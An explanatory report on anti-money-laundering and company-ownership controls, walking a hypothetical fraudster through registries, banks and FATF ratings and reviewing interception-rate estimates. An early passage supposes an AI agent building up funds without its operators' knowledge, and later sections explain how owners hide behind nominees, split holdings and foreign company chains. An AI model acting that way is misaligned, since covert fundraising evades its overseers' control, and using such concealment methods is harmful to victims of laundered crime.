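# How Leaky Anti-Money-Laundering and Company-Ownership Controls Are, and What That Means for AI Agents

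## How the controls are meant to work

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its holder can use it openly. A drug dealer's cash or a fraudster's unexplained bank balance is risky to spend, and laundering lowers the risk. Lawyers call the crime that produced the money the predicate offence and treat the laundering as a second crime. Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls are the laws and private checks that governments use to prevent, detect and punish laundering. Private firms, mainly banks, do most of the daily work. They have to identify their customers, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the authorities.

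Companies cause much of the difficulty. The law treats a company as a person, so it can own a house or hold a bank account in its own name. A shell company can do this with no real operations, staff or significant assets behind it. Every company has at least one beneficial owner, a human being who ultimately owns or controls it, and a large part of AML is trying to find out who that is.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through software, accounts and other people. If one tried to build up funds without its operators' knowledge, it would face the same checks. These were designed for human criminals, and there is a good deal of evidence on how well they work against them.

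### Origins

In *Anti-Money Laundering*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge and the economist Anil Kashyap trace the system to the United States, where Congress laid the foundation with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The act made financial institutions keep records of accounts and transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress has never changed that threshold, so for more than fifty years inflation has made the rule cover more transactions. Laundering itself became a federal crime only in 1986, during the war on drugs. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, was founded in 1989 and focused first on drug money. A year later the US Treasury created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which also targeted terrorist financing and extended compliance duties to more kinds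 of business. Banks had long resisted having to carry out customer due diligence, but now they accepted it with little opposition. The United States also pressed other countries to adopt similar rules. Judge and Kashyap describe this development as "a largely one-way ratchet".

FATF writes standards, and national parliaments and regulators turn them into law. The current standards are the Recommendations, which FATF (2012) adopted that February and last amended in June 2026. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* explains that, on company ownership, the duty to register companies is concrete, while most of the rest only describes an outcome that each country may reach in its own way. FATF grades countries and publishes lists of those that fall short, but it cannot fine anyone. Governments work hard to get off these lists. In June 2026, FATF (2026) removed Algeria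 and Namibia from its list of countries under increased monitoring, after visits to both. In the United States, FinCEN administers the AML rules, receives the reports that banks file, and runs the ownership register.

### Forming the company and naming its owner

Suppose a fraudster called Keller has taken $2 million from several businesses by sending them false invoices. She wants to buy property with the money through a company. This section describes how the controls are meant to work in a country that follows the FATF standard.

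The first control on Keller applies when she forms the company. She, or a company service provider (a business that forms and sells companies for clients), files papers with the official company registry, which has to record the company's name, legal form, registered address, constitution and directors. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) describes a number of registries as passive, storing documents without checking whether they are true. The service provider has a heavier duty than the registry. It must identify Keller as the person behind the order, and the state must supervise it. If she cannot or will not satisfy the provider, it should turn her away. In most cases, US states form companies without asking who the real owner is. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports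 that most states collect some names, such as those of officers or managers, but that these people may not own or control the company.

At the second gate, someone records the beneficial owner. FATF defines this as always a natural person, so neither a company nor software can be the beneficial owner. Countries use two tests to identify that person.

Under the ownership test, anyone who holds a certain percentage of the company, directly or through other companies, counts as a beneficial owner. FATF allows countries to set the threshold at up to 25 percent, which is the figure in US law.

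The control test has no numerical threshold and covers anyone who in fact directs the company, whatever their shareholding. A founder with 5 percent of the shares may hold a special class that carries most of the votes. A lender's loan terms may let it dictate decisions, and a parent may tell a child how to vote the child's shares. US law calls the same test "substantial control".

The ownership and control tests can give different answers for the same person. If Keller owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the company that will buy the property, one way to count her indirect stake is to multiply along the chain. That gives 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent, just under the threshold. But her 60 percent lets her decide how the holding company votes its entire 40 percent, which may be enough to run the buying company if the other shareholders are small and scattered. In that case,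 she should meet the control test.

Under the rules, if neither test identifies anyone, the company or bank enters the senior manager's name on the form instead. FATF notes that this does not make the manager a beneficial owner.

Since 2022 FATF has required countries to keep ownership information in more than one place. The company and a public register or an equivalent must both hold it, and countries add further sources, such as banks' customer files, where the risk calls for them. Whoever holds the information should verify the named person's identity and their status as owner. A passport or a population database is usually enough to confirm that the person exists and is who they claim to be. No database records whether they actually exercise the rights of an owner or take instructions from someone else. A company that fails the checks may be refused registration, fined or removed from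 the register, and the person who signed a false declaration may be prosecuted. FATF says explicitly that verification does not imply a "zero-failure approach".

### How an owner stays off the form

In the simplest case, Keller holds all the shares in her new company, Alder Ltd, and declares that she does. The system works when a clerk checks her declaration against the shareholder list and her passport.

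Suppose five of Keller's friends hold 20 percent each and agree to do as she says. The clerk has five genuine passports and a shareholder list that matches the declaration. Nobody reaches 25 percent, so the ownership test finds no owner. The control test ought to find Keller, since she directs all five shareholders, but no document the clerk can see records their agreement. So the clerk falls back on the senior manager, who is a sixth friend. FATF gives an innocent example of a company with nobody over the threshold, in which the threshold is 20 percent and six shareholders are enough. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, objected to a footnote in the draft of FATF's guidance that would have excused nominees with small holdings from disclosure. Its objection was that one owner could divide a large holding among many such nominees.

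The friends are nominees, people who lend their names as owner or director on someone else's behalf. Many nominees are harmless. A bank may hold shares in its own name for its customers, and in Germany employees have representatives on supervisory boards. But FATF also describes a trade in "signatures for sale", in which service providers market nominees who know nothing about the company. A private contract leaves the real owner in charge, and in some documented cases the nominee has signed an undated resignation letter so that the owner can dismiss them at any time, even retroactively. Other nominees have no contract. They are relatives, employees, or people short of money who sign for a fee.

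FATF lets countries control nominees by making them disclose whom they act for, licensing them, or banning the practice. None of these measures reaches an informal nominee, such as a friend, who keeps quiet. FATF more or less concedes this when it advises countries to rely on penalties for false declarations in such cases. A friend who signs a false statement commits an offence, and a detective can use that to put pressure on them. But this only helps once somebody has begun to investigate.

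A chain of companies can hide an owner even when every shareholder list is accurate. Keller owns Cedar, in a third country. Cedar owns Birch, in a second country, and Birch owns Alder. The clerk at Alder's registry sees that Birch owns Alder, which is true but doesn't identify Keller. If Alder's country requires the company to name its beneficial owner, Keller still has to lie on that form or have somebody lie for her. To expose the lie, the clerk would need records from two foreign registries, one of which may not collect owners' names or may not answer. In an example from FATF, a company, the provider that formed it, its nominee director and the company that owns it are each in a different country. FATF warns that such structures can escape national supervision. A chain can also have a nominee at the top.

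### The bank

Alder now needs a bank account. The bank, a private firm that stands to lose if it gets the check wrong, must identify the company and its beneficial owner, verify who they are, understand what the business does, and keep monitoring it. This is called customer due diligence. In the United States, a rule FinCEN issued in 2016 requires banks to ask companies for their beneficial owners. Until February 2026, banks had to ask each time a company opened an account. An order that month, which GAO describes, lets them ask once, when the company first becomes a customer, and again only if new facts cast doubt on the answer or the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The bank's check matters more in the United States than elsewhere because FinCEN exempted domestic companies from its ownership register in March 2025.

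Under the risk-based approach, a bank checks riskier customers more closely, so a new company with a foreign parent and no employees gets more scrutiny than a local bakery. Since February 2025, the FATF Recommendations have required countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low. If Alder's answers do not satisfy the bank, it should refuse the account and consider reporting the attempt.

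If Keller is refused at any of these first three gates, she loses time and perhaps a fee, but she keeps the $2 million and can go to another provider or bank. So the strength of each gate depends less on the average firm than on the most careless one she can find.

Suppose a bank accepts her. Alder told it to expect modest monthly payments from furniture shops, but $400,000 arrives from strangers in a week and leaves within days. The fourth gate, payment monitoring, is meant to catch this. Software compares activity with what the bank expects of such a customer and flags anything unusual to staff, who may ask for an explanation or hold the payment. Staff can also see some of what other banks know, because banks must send certain details with a transfer. The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). FATF revised its own version in June 2025,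 adding duties to pass on information about the recipient, and expects countries to be ready by the end of 2030, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

If the explanation does not convince the bank's staff, they reach the fifth gate and file a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN. The bank needs only a suspicion, not proof of a crime, and it must not tell Keller about the report. US law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, and Judge and Kashyap note that the Patriot Act strengthened both this protection and the secrecy rule. If the bank fails to report, the regulator can fine it. Filing a report does not by itself freeze anything, and what happens next depends on public officials.

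### Tracing, freezing, confiscating

An analyst reads the report, connects it with complaints from the defrauded businesses, and sends the file to the police. Detectives demand records from the bank, see where the money went, and try to identify the person behind Alder. An accurate ownership record would save them months. Without one they must write to foreign authorities, and FATF warns that delays in this kind of cooperation can defeat the investigation. If they act before the money leaves the account, a judge or prosecutor freezes it, so that Keller still owns the money but cannot move it.

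Freezing is temporary. Keller can permanently lose some or all of the $2 million only at the last stage, confiscation, which requires the state to go to court and connect the money to a crime. In criminal proceedings, confiscation normally follows a conviction. Some countries, including the United States, also allow a civil case against the property itself, which has a lower standard of proof and doesn't require a conviction. If the state loses, the court releases the money to Keller.

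### Three questions about whether it works

People who ask whether AML works may have any of three questions in mind, and the evidence on one does not settle the others.

The first is whether firms follow the rules, such as whether the provider asked for Keller's passport and whether the bank filed its report. Inspectors can check files, and researchers can pose as customers and count how many firms ask for identification.

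The usual measure of whether the controls stop criminal money is the interception rate, which is the amount the authorities freeze, seize or confiscate divided by an estimate of all criminal proceeds. The rate depends on which of those amounts is used, since courts release some of what the police freeze. The estimate of proceeds is also rough, because people are trying to hide the money. The rate also leaves out deterrence, such as when a criminal keeps cash at home after hearing that banks ask questions.

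Governments built the system in the hope that making crime less profitable would reduce it. Paperwork and confiscated money were means to that end.

Any combination of answers to these questions is possible. A bank may comply fully and file a report that nobody reads, so the money still gets through. Police may seize a great deal from traffickers who treat the loss as a business expense and carry on. Or the authorities may seize almost nothing while some would-be fraudsters give up because hiding the proceeds has become too much trouble. The third question, whether the controls reduce crime, is the hardest to study because so many countries adopted similar rules under the same pressure that few remain for comparison. Judge and Kashyap think the system is obviously better than having no rules at all. They find it much harder to say how well it meets its aims against a more realistic benchmark,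 though several signs suggest to them that it falls far short of what is possible.

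## Estimates of the share of criminal money that is stopped

The interception rate is the money that authorities took from criminals divided by an estimate of what crime earned. Published rates range from 0.05 percent to 4.4 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the rates count. The numerator can be money frozen or money confiscated. The denominator can be everything that crime earned or only the part that criminals launder, and it can cover all crimes or a handful of illegal markets.

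### The United Nations estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) combined earlier global and national studies of criminal earnings to estimate criminal proceeds in 2009 at $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 percent of world GDP, with a range of 2.3 to 5.5 percent. They estimated that $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. Of that $1.6 trillion, they estimated that the authorities seized or froze much less than 1 percent, "probably around 0.2%".

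Pietschmann and Walker's key findings give no dollar figure for the seizures, but 0.2 percent of $1.6 trillion is $3.2 billion. Dividing that by all criminal proceeds lowers the rate to 0.15 percent. Dividing it by the laundered earnings of transnational organised crime alone, which they put at $580 billion, raises the rate to about 0.55 percent, although the $3.2 billion would then include some seizures from other crimes.

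The $1.6 trillion falls inside a range that the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed in 1998, which put money laundering at 2 to 5 percent of world GDP. This is weak confirmation, because some of the pooled studies may have relied on the same range. Pietschmann and Walker say that no method of estimating laundering is a gold standard. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review by an IMF lawyer, repeats the IMF range and concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering. That conclusion may be right, but nobody has revised the range in 28 years, so it can't be used to judge whether laundering has risen or fallen as a share of GDP.

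### Europol's estimates

Europol, the EU's police agency, did more work on measuring the amount stopped. For *Does crime still pay?* (2016), it asked national asset recovery offices, which trace criminal property, how much they had frozen and confiscated from 2010 to 2014. Offices in 25 of the 28 member states answered. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for frozen assets and only 15 for confiscated ones.

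Europol averaged the frozen amounts, leaving out the highest and lowest, and got €96.3 million a year per country. This was about 0.018 percent of the average GDP of the countries that answered. Europol assumed that the same percentage held for the whole EU, which gave €2.4 billion frozen a year. The same procedure gave €1.2 billion confiscated. Europol then divided both totals by €110 billion, the yearly revenue of illegal markets in the EU as estimated by a research project led by the Italian institute Transcrime. By this calculation, 2.2 percent of the revenue was frozen and 1.1 percent was confiscated.

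Leaving out the highest value had a large effect. In each of the five years, the largest amount any single office reported as frozen was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, well above Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Europol wanted a conservative average, and these figures may be inflated because some offices reported everything they were holding rather than what they froze that year. But if even the lowest figure, €4.4 billion, was a true yearly amount, one office alone froze 4 percent of the €110 billion.

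Europol also concluded that about half of all frozen assets end in confiscation. It divided the yearly total for confiscations by the yearly total for freezes, rather than following particular assets through the courts. But fewer offices supplied confiscation figures than freezing figures, and a confiscation usually comes three to six years after the freeze. Some countries also return money to victims before the final judgment and leave it out of their confiscation figures. The estimate is a rough guide at best, which matters because others have since used it.

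Europol's next estimate used new figures for both seizures and criminal revenues. RAND's *Understanding the revenues earned on criminal markets* put the revenues of nine criminal markets in the EU at €92 billion to €188 billion in 2019. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported in *Europol: Money Laundering at the Heart of a Multi-Billion EU Criminal Economy* that member states seized roughly €8.2 billion in 2020 and 2021 together. That is €4.1 billion a year, or about 2.2 to 4.5 percent of RAND's revenue estimate.

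Europol published that range in September 2023 but said in the same passage that it was too low. Paulic quotes Europol's reasoning in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*: even €188 billion was "undoubtedly an underestimation", so seizures must come to less than 2 percent of what organised crime earns. Seizures of €4.1 billion are under 2 percent only if proceeds exceed €205 billion. That may well be true, since the nine markets RAND covered are not all of organised crime. But the 2 percent figure then depends on a judgement about the proceeds RAND left out, which nobody had measured.

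The figure had changed again by January 2026, when EU justice ministers met in Nicosia. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* describes a working paper by the Cypriot presidency that put organised crime's income at no less than €139 billion a year and the confiscation rate below 2 percent. Europol's earlier figure was for seizures. Seizures of €4.1 billion are 2.9 percent of €139 billion, so "below 2 percent" would be wrong for seizures. It is probably right for confiscations, since the rate would be around 1.5 percent if courts confirm about half of seizures.

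### Changing only the bottom

To see how much the share depends on the estimate of proceeds, we can keep Europol's amounts for 2010 to 2014 and swap in the other estimates. The years don't match, so this is only an illustration.

| Estimate of yearly criminal proceeds in the EU | Amount | €2.4 billion frozen | €1.2 billion confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, low end | €92 billion | 2.6% | 1.3% |
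| Transcrime project, which Europol used | €110 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Cypriot presidency | €139 billion | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| RAND, high end | €188 billion | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| The UN's 3.6 percent of GDP, applied to the EU | €440 billion | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Every row uses the same amount of frozen money, but the rate varies by a factor of almost five. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Pietschmann and Walker found that criminal proceeds tend to be a larger share of GDP in developing countries than in rich ones.

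Europol's rate of 2.2 percent is roughly ten times the UN's 0.2 percent, for two reasons that matter about equally. Relative to GDP, Europol's estimate of criminal proceeds was about a third of the laundered amount that the UN used, and European countries froze about three times as much as the UN figures imply for the world. In a footnote, Europol instead attributes its higher rates to dividing by all criminal proceeds and not only the laundered part, but this would lower the rates, because total proceeds are the larger amount.

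### From an order to money in hand

The numerator also varies with the stage at which the money is counted. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, gives two amounts for 2025 in *Seizures and confiscation of criminal assets*. Courts and other authorities granted freezing orders worth €1.13 billion in its cases, which was the damage they thought the state might recover from the defendants. The EPPO actually froze €288.93 million, the value of the assets it found.

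So police found about 26 cents for every euro on the orders. In Keller's case, a judge might sign an order for $2 million and the police might find a little over $500,000. She may have spent the rest or put it in somebody else's name. Some of the gap may close later, since police may not find the assets covered by a December order until the following spring. But the state can keep the €288.93 million only if the seizures are upheld at trial.

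American figures show a wider gap at the next stage, between seizure and forfeiture. Judge and Kashyap quote figures from the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for three years of cases whose main suspect was named in a report from a bank or other firm. Investigators seized $7.7 billion in those cases, and forfeitures came to $225 million, or about 3 percent of that. Officials could describe the same cases with either figure, though the final share forfeited may be much higher because forfeiture takes years.

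### Ronald Pol's tenth of a percent

Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who wrote a doctoral thesis on whether AML policy works, gives the lowest estimate. *The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) concludes that AML has less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances and that criminals keep up to 99.95 percent of their proceeds. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the amounts behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion and regulators fine them another $8 billion.

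Pol gave part of the derivation in a podcast interview with Livera, *The ineffectiveness of AML* (2021). He started from the UN's 0.2 percent and said that Europol's later work lowers it to about 0.1 percent, even on the UN's own data. He was presumably referring to Europol's finding that courts confiscate about half of what the police freeze, which would halve the UN's figure. He then said that his latest update gives 0.05 percent, without giving the steps. The same halving would produce that figure, since $3 billion out of $3 trillion is 0.1 percent, and 0.05 percent remains if half of the $3 billion goes back to its owners. If he got there this way, both figures depend on a UN estimate qualified with "probably" and on a ratio from a partial survey of European offices.

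The $3 trillion figure is reasonable if one accepts the UN's method, because 3.6 percent of world GDP was about that much in the late 2010s. The $3 billion figure looks low, and the best evidence is an earlier calculation by Pol himself. *Ron Pol details his research*, an article about a 2018 study, puts forfeitures in the United States alone at $4.4 to $4.6 billion in 2014. Adding Europol's €1.2 billion for the EU gives about $6 billion from two jurisdictions, or 0.2 percent of $3 trillion. That is double the rate implied by $3 billion, but it does not make the system look much better. Pol notes that American forfeitures swing from year to year, so the 2014 total may have been unusually high.

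In the same article Pol divides the American forfeitures by $364 billion, which gives about 1.2 percent. The $364 billion covers only financial crime and drugs, not tax evasion, human smuggling or corruption. The 2018 study used countries' own data and found national rates between 0.1 and 3.3 percent. New Zealand had the highest rate, but Pol warns that its data omitted important kinds of crime. In the 2020 paper he calls the data "poorly validated" and says that the findings can't be definitive. I'd trust the order of magnitude of his estimates more than the exact figures.

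### What the controls cost

Pol compared $300 billion in costs with $3 billion in recoveries, and other estimates of the cost are similar. Judge and Kashyap cite an annual survey by LexisNexis, a company that sells compliance software, which put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives a figure of more than $200 billion for 2023. These totals cover more than AML. Judge and Kashyap say the AML part is hard to separate because banks run AML checks together with other compliance work, such as enforcing sanctions.

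A bigger problem with the hundred-to-one ratio is that it counts recovered money as the only benefit and so leaves out the value of preventing crime. Pietschmann and Walker report that drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn from it. If the same were true of all crime, which is a generous assumption, cutting $3 trillion in proceeds by 5 percent would avoid $300 billion in harm, enough to cover the cost of the whole system. Nobody knows whether the controls actually reduce proceeds by 5 percent or not at all.

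Governments have collected little information that would help estimate the share of criminal money that is stopped. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* summarises a GAO study of the American agencies that fight illicit finance. GAO found that the agencies had no overarching joint goal and did not collect or assess performance information, so the effect of their work is unknown. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules to lighten the burden on banks and judge their AML programmes more by outcomes than by procedure.

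### What the rate leaves out

Pol quotes the criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday in support of his view, but they hold that no total for laundered money is credible, whether for the world or for a single country. If they are right, the denominator of every fraction above, including Pol's, is a guess, and a government can't use a fall in the total as proof that its policy works. Europol accepted part of this in 2016, when it called many estimates of criminal profits "mythical numbers", an older phrase of Reuter's.

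The objection casts more doubt on the exact rates than on their general size. For the EU to have frozen even 10 percent of criminal proceeds in 2020 and 2021, those proceeds would have to have been only €41 billion a year, less than half of RAND's low estimate. However, the rates can't be reliably compared over time. Europol's rate went from 2.2 percent to a range of 2.2 to 4.4 percent, but its method also changed, so it is impossible to tell whether the police got better.

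Seizure figures also leave out money that criminals never try to move, or that a bank turns away. Judge and Kashyap point out that a very effective system would seize little, because few people would test it, while a useless one might seize large sums during a crime wave. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the money blog Moneyness, also counts the cost of the detours criminals take to avoid the controls, which it calls an "AML tax".

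A guest commentary for RUSI puts a price on those detours, citing recent research that found professional launderers charge a median commission of 8 to 9 percent. On Keller's $2 million, that comes to about $170,000. If the authorities intercept 2 percent of criminal money, her expected loss from seizure is $40,000. The fee may therefore cost her about four times as much as seizure, but the interception rate doesn't include it. The commentary concludes that the fee is an inconvenience and a business expense, since she still keeps around 90 percent. Some of the fee would exist even without AML rules, because somebody has to carry the cash and risk arrest.

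The published rates are averages, so they also don't show how losses are distributed among criminals. A 2 percent rate could mean that every criminal loses 2 percent of their money, or that one in fifty loses everything. Someone deciding whether to launder money would see these as very different risks.

Other omissions make the system look better than it is. The top of the fraction includes cash that police found in the boot of a car, or a house that an informant told them about, even if no bank reported anything. None of the estimates above separates these seizures from the ones that AML rules produced. The IRS figures come closer to doing so. In more than 83 percent of the investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution, the main suspect had a related report on file, but that report did not necessarily start the case or even help it. Firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports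 in 2022, so an active criminal could easily be in one that no investigator needed.

### Compared with no rules at all

Judge and Kashyap base their claim that the system is obviously better than nothing mostly on how investigators use the reports. They cite a GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies, covering 2015 to 2018. At every agency, a majority had used the reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72 percent of respondents had used them in existing ones. They also think that banks' AML systems probably helped a group of governments block or freeze more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets by March 2023.

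The $58 billion is about 18 times the amount of criminal money stopped worldwide each year, based on the UN's 0.2 percent estimate. The comparison is loose because sanctions don't require proof that the money came from crime. Still, it suggests that banks can freeze a great deal of money when a government gives them a list of names, whereas with ordinary criminal money most of the work is finding the names.

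Judge and Kashyap go further and say there is "no doubt" that the system makes a difference in deterring crime. Their evidence shows that the reports help investigators catch people and seize assets, but not that this deters crime.

The most thorough recent review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Coda Story quotes the review's conclusion that the failure to reduce either laundering or the underlying crimes is "uncontested", and that costs are certainly in the hundreds of billions of dollars, although specific estimates are lacking. An earlier review in the same journal, *Money Laundering* (Levi and Reuter, 2006), also found weak effects on crime.

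Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises Nazzari and Reuter's article, which faults rich countries for pressing the rules on poorer ones while leaving gaps at home, such as those for American lawyers and real estate agents. It also faults regulators for supervising banks poorly. Banks earn good money from launderers, and the fines don't seem to offset this. Nearly every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has been fined, in many cases after violations that involved the board of directors, and studies of share prices find that the fines have no effect or a slightly positive one. Poor countries also suffer because banks cut ties with places they consider risky, which is why South Sudan has trouble getting international finance.

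"Uncontested" is too strong, given what Judge and Kashyap wrote a year earlier. Judge and Kashyap also compare the present with a world without the rules, while Nazzari and Reuter look for a change over the decades in which the rules multiplied. A system that did most of its good early on, or only stopped things from getting worse, could look effective in the first comparison but not in the second. The two reviews agree where they overlap. Nazzari and Reuter also found that suspicion reports help American investigators build cases against drug traffickers, human smugglers and others who launder large sums, often by corroborating what the police already had.

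## FATF's ratings of how well national systems work

Countries count seizures so differently that the totals are a poor way to compare their performance. FATF relies on judgement instead. In what it calls a mutual evaluation, it sends officials from several countries to examine another country's laws and how well they work, and to award grades on a common scale. FATF and the nine regional bodies that apply its standards together cover 205 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*.

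### How a mutual evaluation works

FATF's president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained officials, and FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the country has no say in the choice. The team first spends about four months reading the country's laws and regulations. It drafts a grade of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant for each of FATF's 40 Recommendations. The top two grades count as a pass. A country can do well on this part just by having the right laws, such as ones that make laundering a crime (Recommendation 3) and require banks to identify their customers (Recommendation 10).

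The team then visits the country, talks to officials and firms, and grades results on 11 "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. Again, the top two grades count as a pass. FATF (2022) defines "moderate" as an outcome achieved to some extent, with major improvements needed. Outcome 5 is that criminals cannot misuse companies and that the authorities can find out who owns them. Outcome 8 is that the state confiscates the proceeds of crime. Officials from other governments discuss the draft and can challenge it before FATF publishes it.

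Bad grades can lead to a further review. Under the rules FATF described in 2022, a country qualifies if it fails 20 of the Recommendations, or three of the six that FATF considers most basic. It also qualifies if it is graded low on six outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two of those low. A country with serious weaknesses may end up on the "grey list", formally called jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and gets off it by completing an action plan. Bulgaria committed to reforms in October 2023. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to check, and on 30 October it removed Bulgaria along with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the "black list" still consists of Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks other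 countries to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply stricter checks to Burma.

### The distribution of grades

FATF's 2022 overview covers the 120 countries assessed since 2013. On average, they passed 76 percent of the Recommendations and 21 percent of the outcomes. FATF's own members passed 43 percent of the outcomes, compared with 14 percent for other countries, but they did badly on some of the outcomes that would matter most to Keller.

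| Outcome | FATF members that passed | Other countries that passed | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, lawyers and other firms apply the controls (4) | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Criminals cannot misuse companies (5) | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| The state prosecutes launderers (7) | 32% | 1% | 9% |
| The state confiscates criminal proceeds (8) | 39% | 12% | 19% |

The 3 percent on outcome 4 is about three countries, none of them a FATF member. The grade combines kinds of firms that performed very differently. FATF looked more closely at 59 of the reports. In 72 percent of those 59, it found that banks filed suspicion reports in line with the country's risks. The figure was 6 percent for lawyers and notaries, and the same for company service providers.

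Laws on company ownership were also weak, with only about half of the countries passing. Nearly all had a company registry, and 68 percent of the sample also used other sources of ownership information. Every country that passed outcome 5 used several sources, but 84 percent of the countries that did so still got a low or moderate grade. Around two-thirds of the sample allowed nominees, and little more than a third had adequate measures to contain the risk.

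All 59 countries could confiscate property after a conviction, and 37 could do so without one, but FATF concluded that few countries seemed to make confiscation a priority.

The gap between 76 and 21 percent is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The 76 percent includes upgrades for laws that countries fixed after their evaluations, while the results grades come from the original reports. In the ratings table that FATF (2025) published, for example, Albania failed at least nine Recommendations in December 2018 and no more than three by May 2023, but its 11 results grades are identical in both entries. Its results may have improved, but nobody had graded them again. On the other hand, the bar for results is not obviously higher, since a law with "moderate shortcomings" fails while an outcome that needs "moderate improvements" passes.

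### The new round, 2025 and 2026

FATF published the first two of its own reports under a revised method in December 2025 and adopted three more in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). The revision split the old outcome 4, so outcome 3 now covers banks and other financial firms together with their regulators, while outcome 4 covers lawyers, estate agents, company service providers and other businesses outside finance. By 26 May 2026, FATF had listed grades for seven countries (FATF, 2026).

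| Country | Recommendations passed, of 40 | Outcomes passed, of 11 | Financial firms (3) | Other businesses (4) | Misuse of companies (5) | Confiscation (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Austria | 39 | 3 | Substantial | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | Substantial | Moderate | High | High |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |
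| Italy | 36 | 8 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The seven countries passed 43 of 77 outcomes, or 56 percent, and none got a low grade on any of them. Seven countries are too few to show that the world has improved, and five of them are FATF members, which did better in the last round too. Belgium has nine moderate grades and no low ones, so its results would not trigger a review under the 2022 rules.

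The evaluation of the United States came out at the start of December 2026. Assessors from FATF and two of its regional bodies had visited in March (FATF, 2026), a year after FinCEN exempted domestic companies from the ownership register. *FATF US evaluation 2026*, by the offshore-finance writer Charles Pycraft (2026), reports that the country got a low grade for ownership transparency. This is the bottom grade, given when a country has not achieved an outcome or has achieved it only to a negligible extent. FATF also put the United States in enhanced follow-up, which requires more frequent reporting than usual and is separate from the grey list. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a second weakness in how the country regulates professionals outside finance. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026)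 reports the overall finding that the country falls short in combating money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation.

### Malaysia: full marks for laws

Malaysia passed all 40 Recommendations. Suppose Keller brought her $2 million there and met each control in turn.

She would first need a company. Malaysia's laws on company ownership and its rules on how company service providers must check customers are largely compliant. But the assessors rated the controls' effectiveness as moderate, both for the misuse of companies and for businesses outside finance, which means they need major improvements. The bank should be harder to get past, because the laws on customer due diligence and suspicion reports are fully compliant and the assessors rated supervision and prevention at financial firms as substantial. If the bank reported her, investigators would probably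 make reasonable use of the report, because Malaysia also got a passing grade on financial intelligence.

After that, her chances would improve. The law that makes laundering a crime is rated fully compliant, as are the laws on the duties and powers of the police, but the grades for prosecuting launderers, confiscation and cooperation with foreign authorities are all moderate. Foreign cooperation would matter in Keller's case because her victims and much of the evidence would be abroad.

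The table gives little reason to expect good laws to bring good results. Austria and Latvia each passed 39 Recommendations, yet Austria passed three outcomes and Latvia ten. Serbia failed the Recommendation on confiscation law and passed the outcome on confiscation, while Malaysia did the reverse. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Former senior FATF figure claims 'little evidence'*, reports that David Lewis, FATF's executive secretary until 2021, sees little evidence that compliance with the Recommendations leads to effective outcomes. Lewis pointed out that the Cayman Islands was among those that had passed all 40.

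### Do the outcomes measure results?

In *Speech by David Lewis* (2019), Lewis, then still at FATF, said that every country evaluated needed fundamental or major improvements in how firms applied preventive measures. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, quote him as saying in 2019 that there was "a 100% failure rate" on the measures expected of banks.

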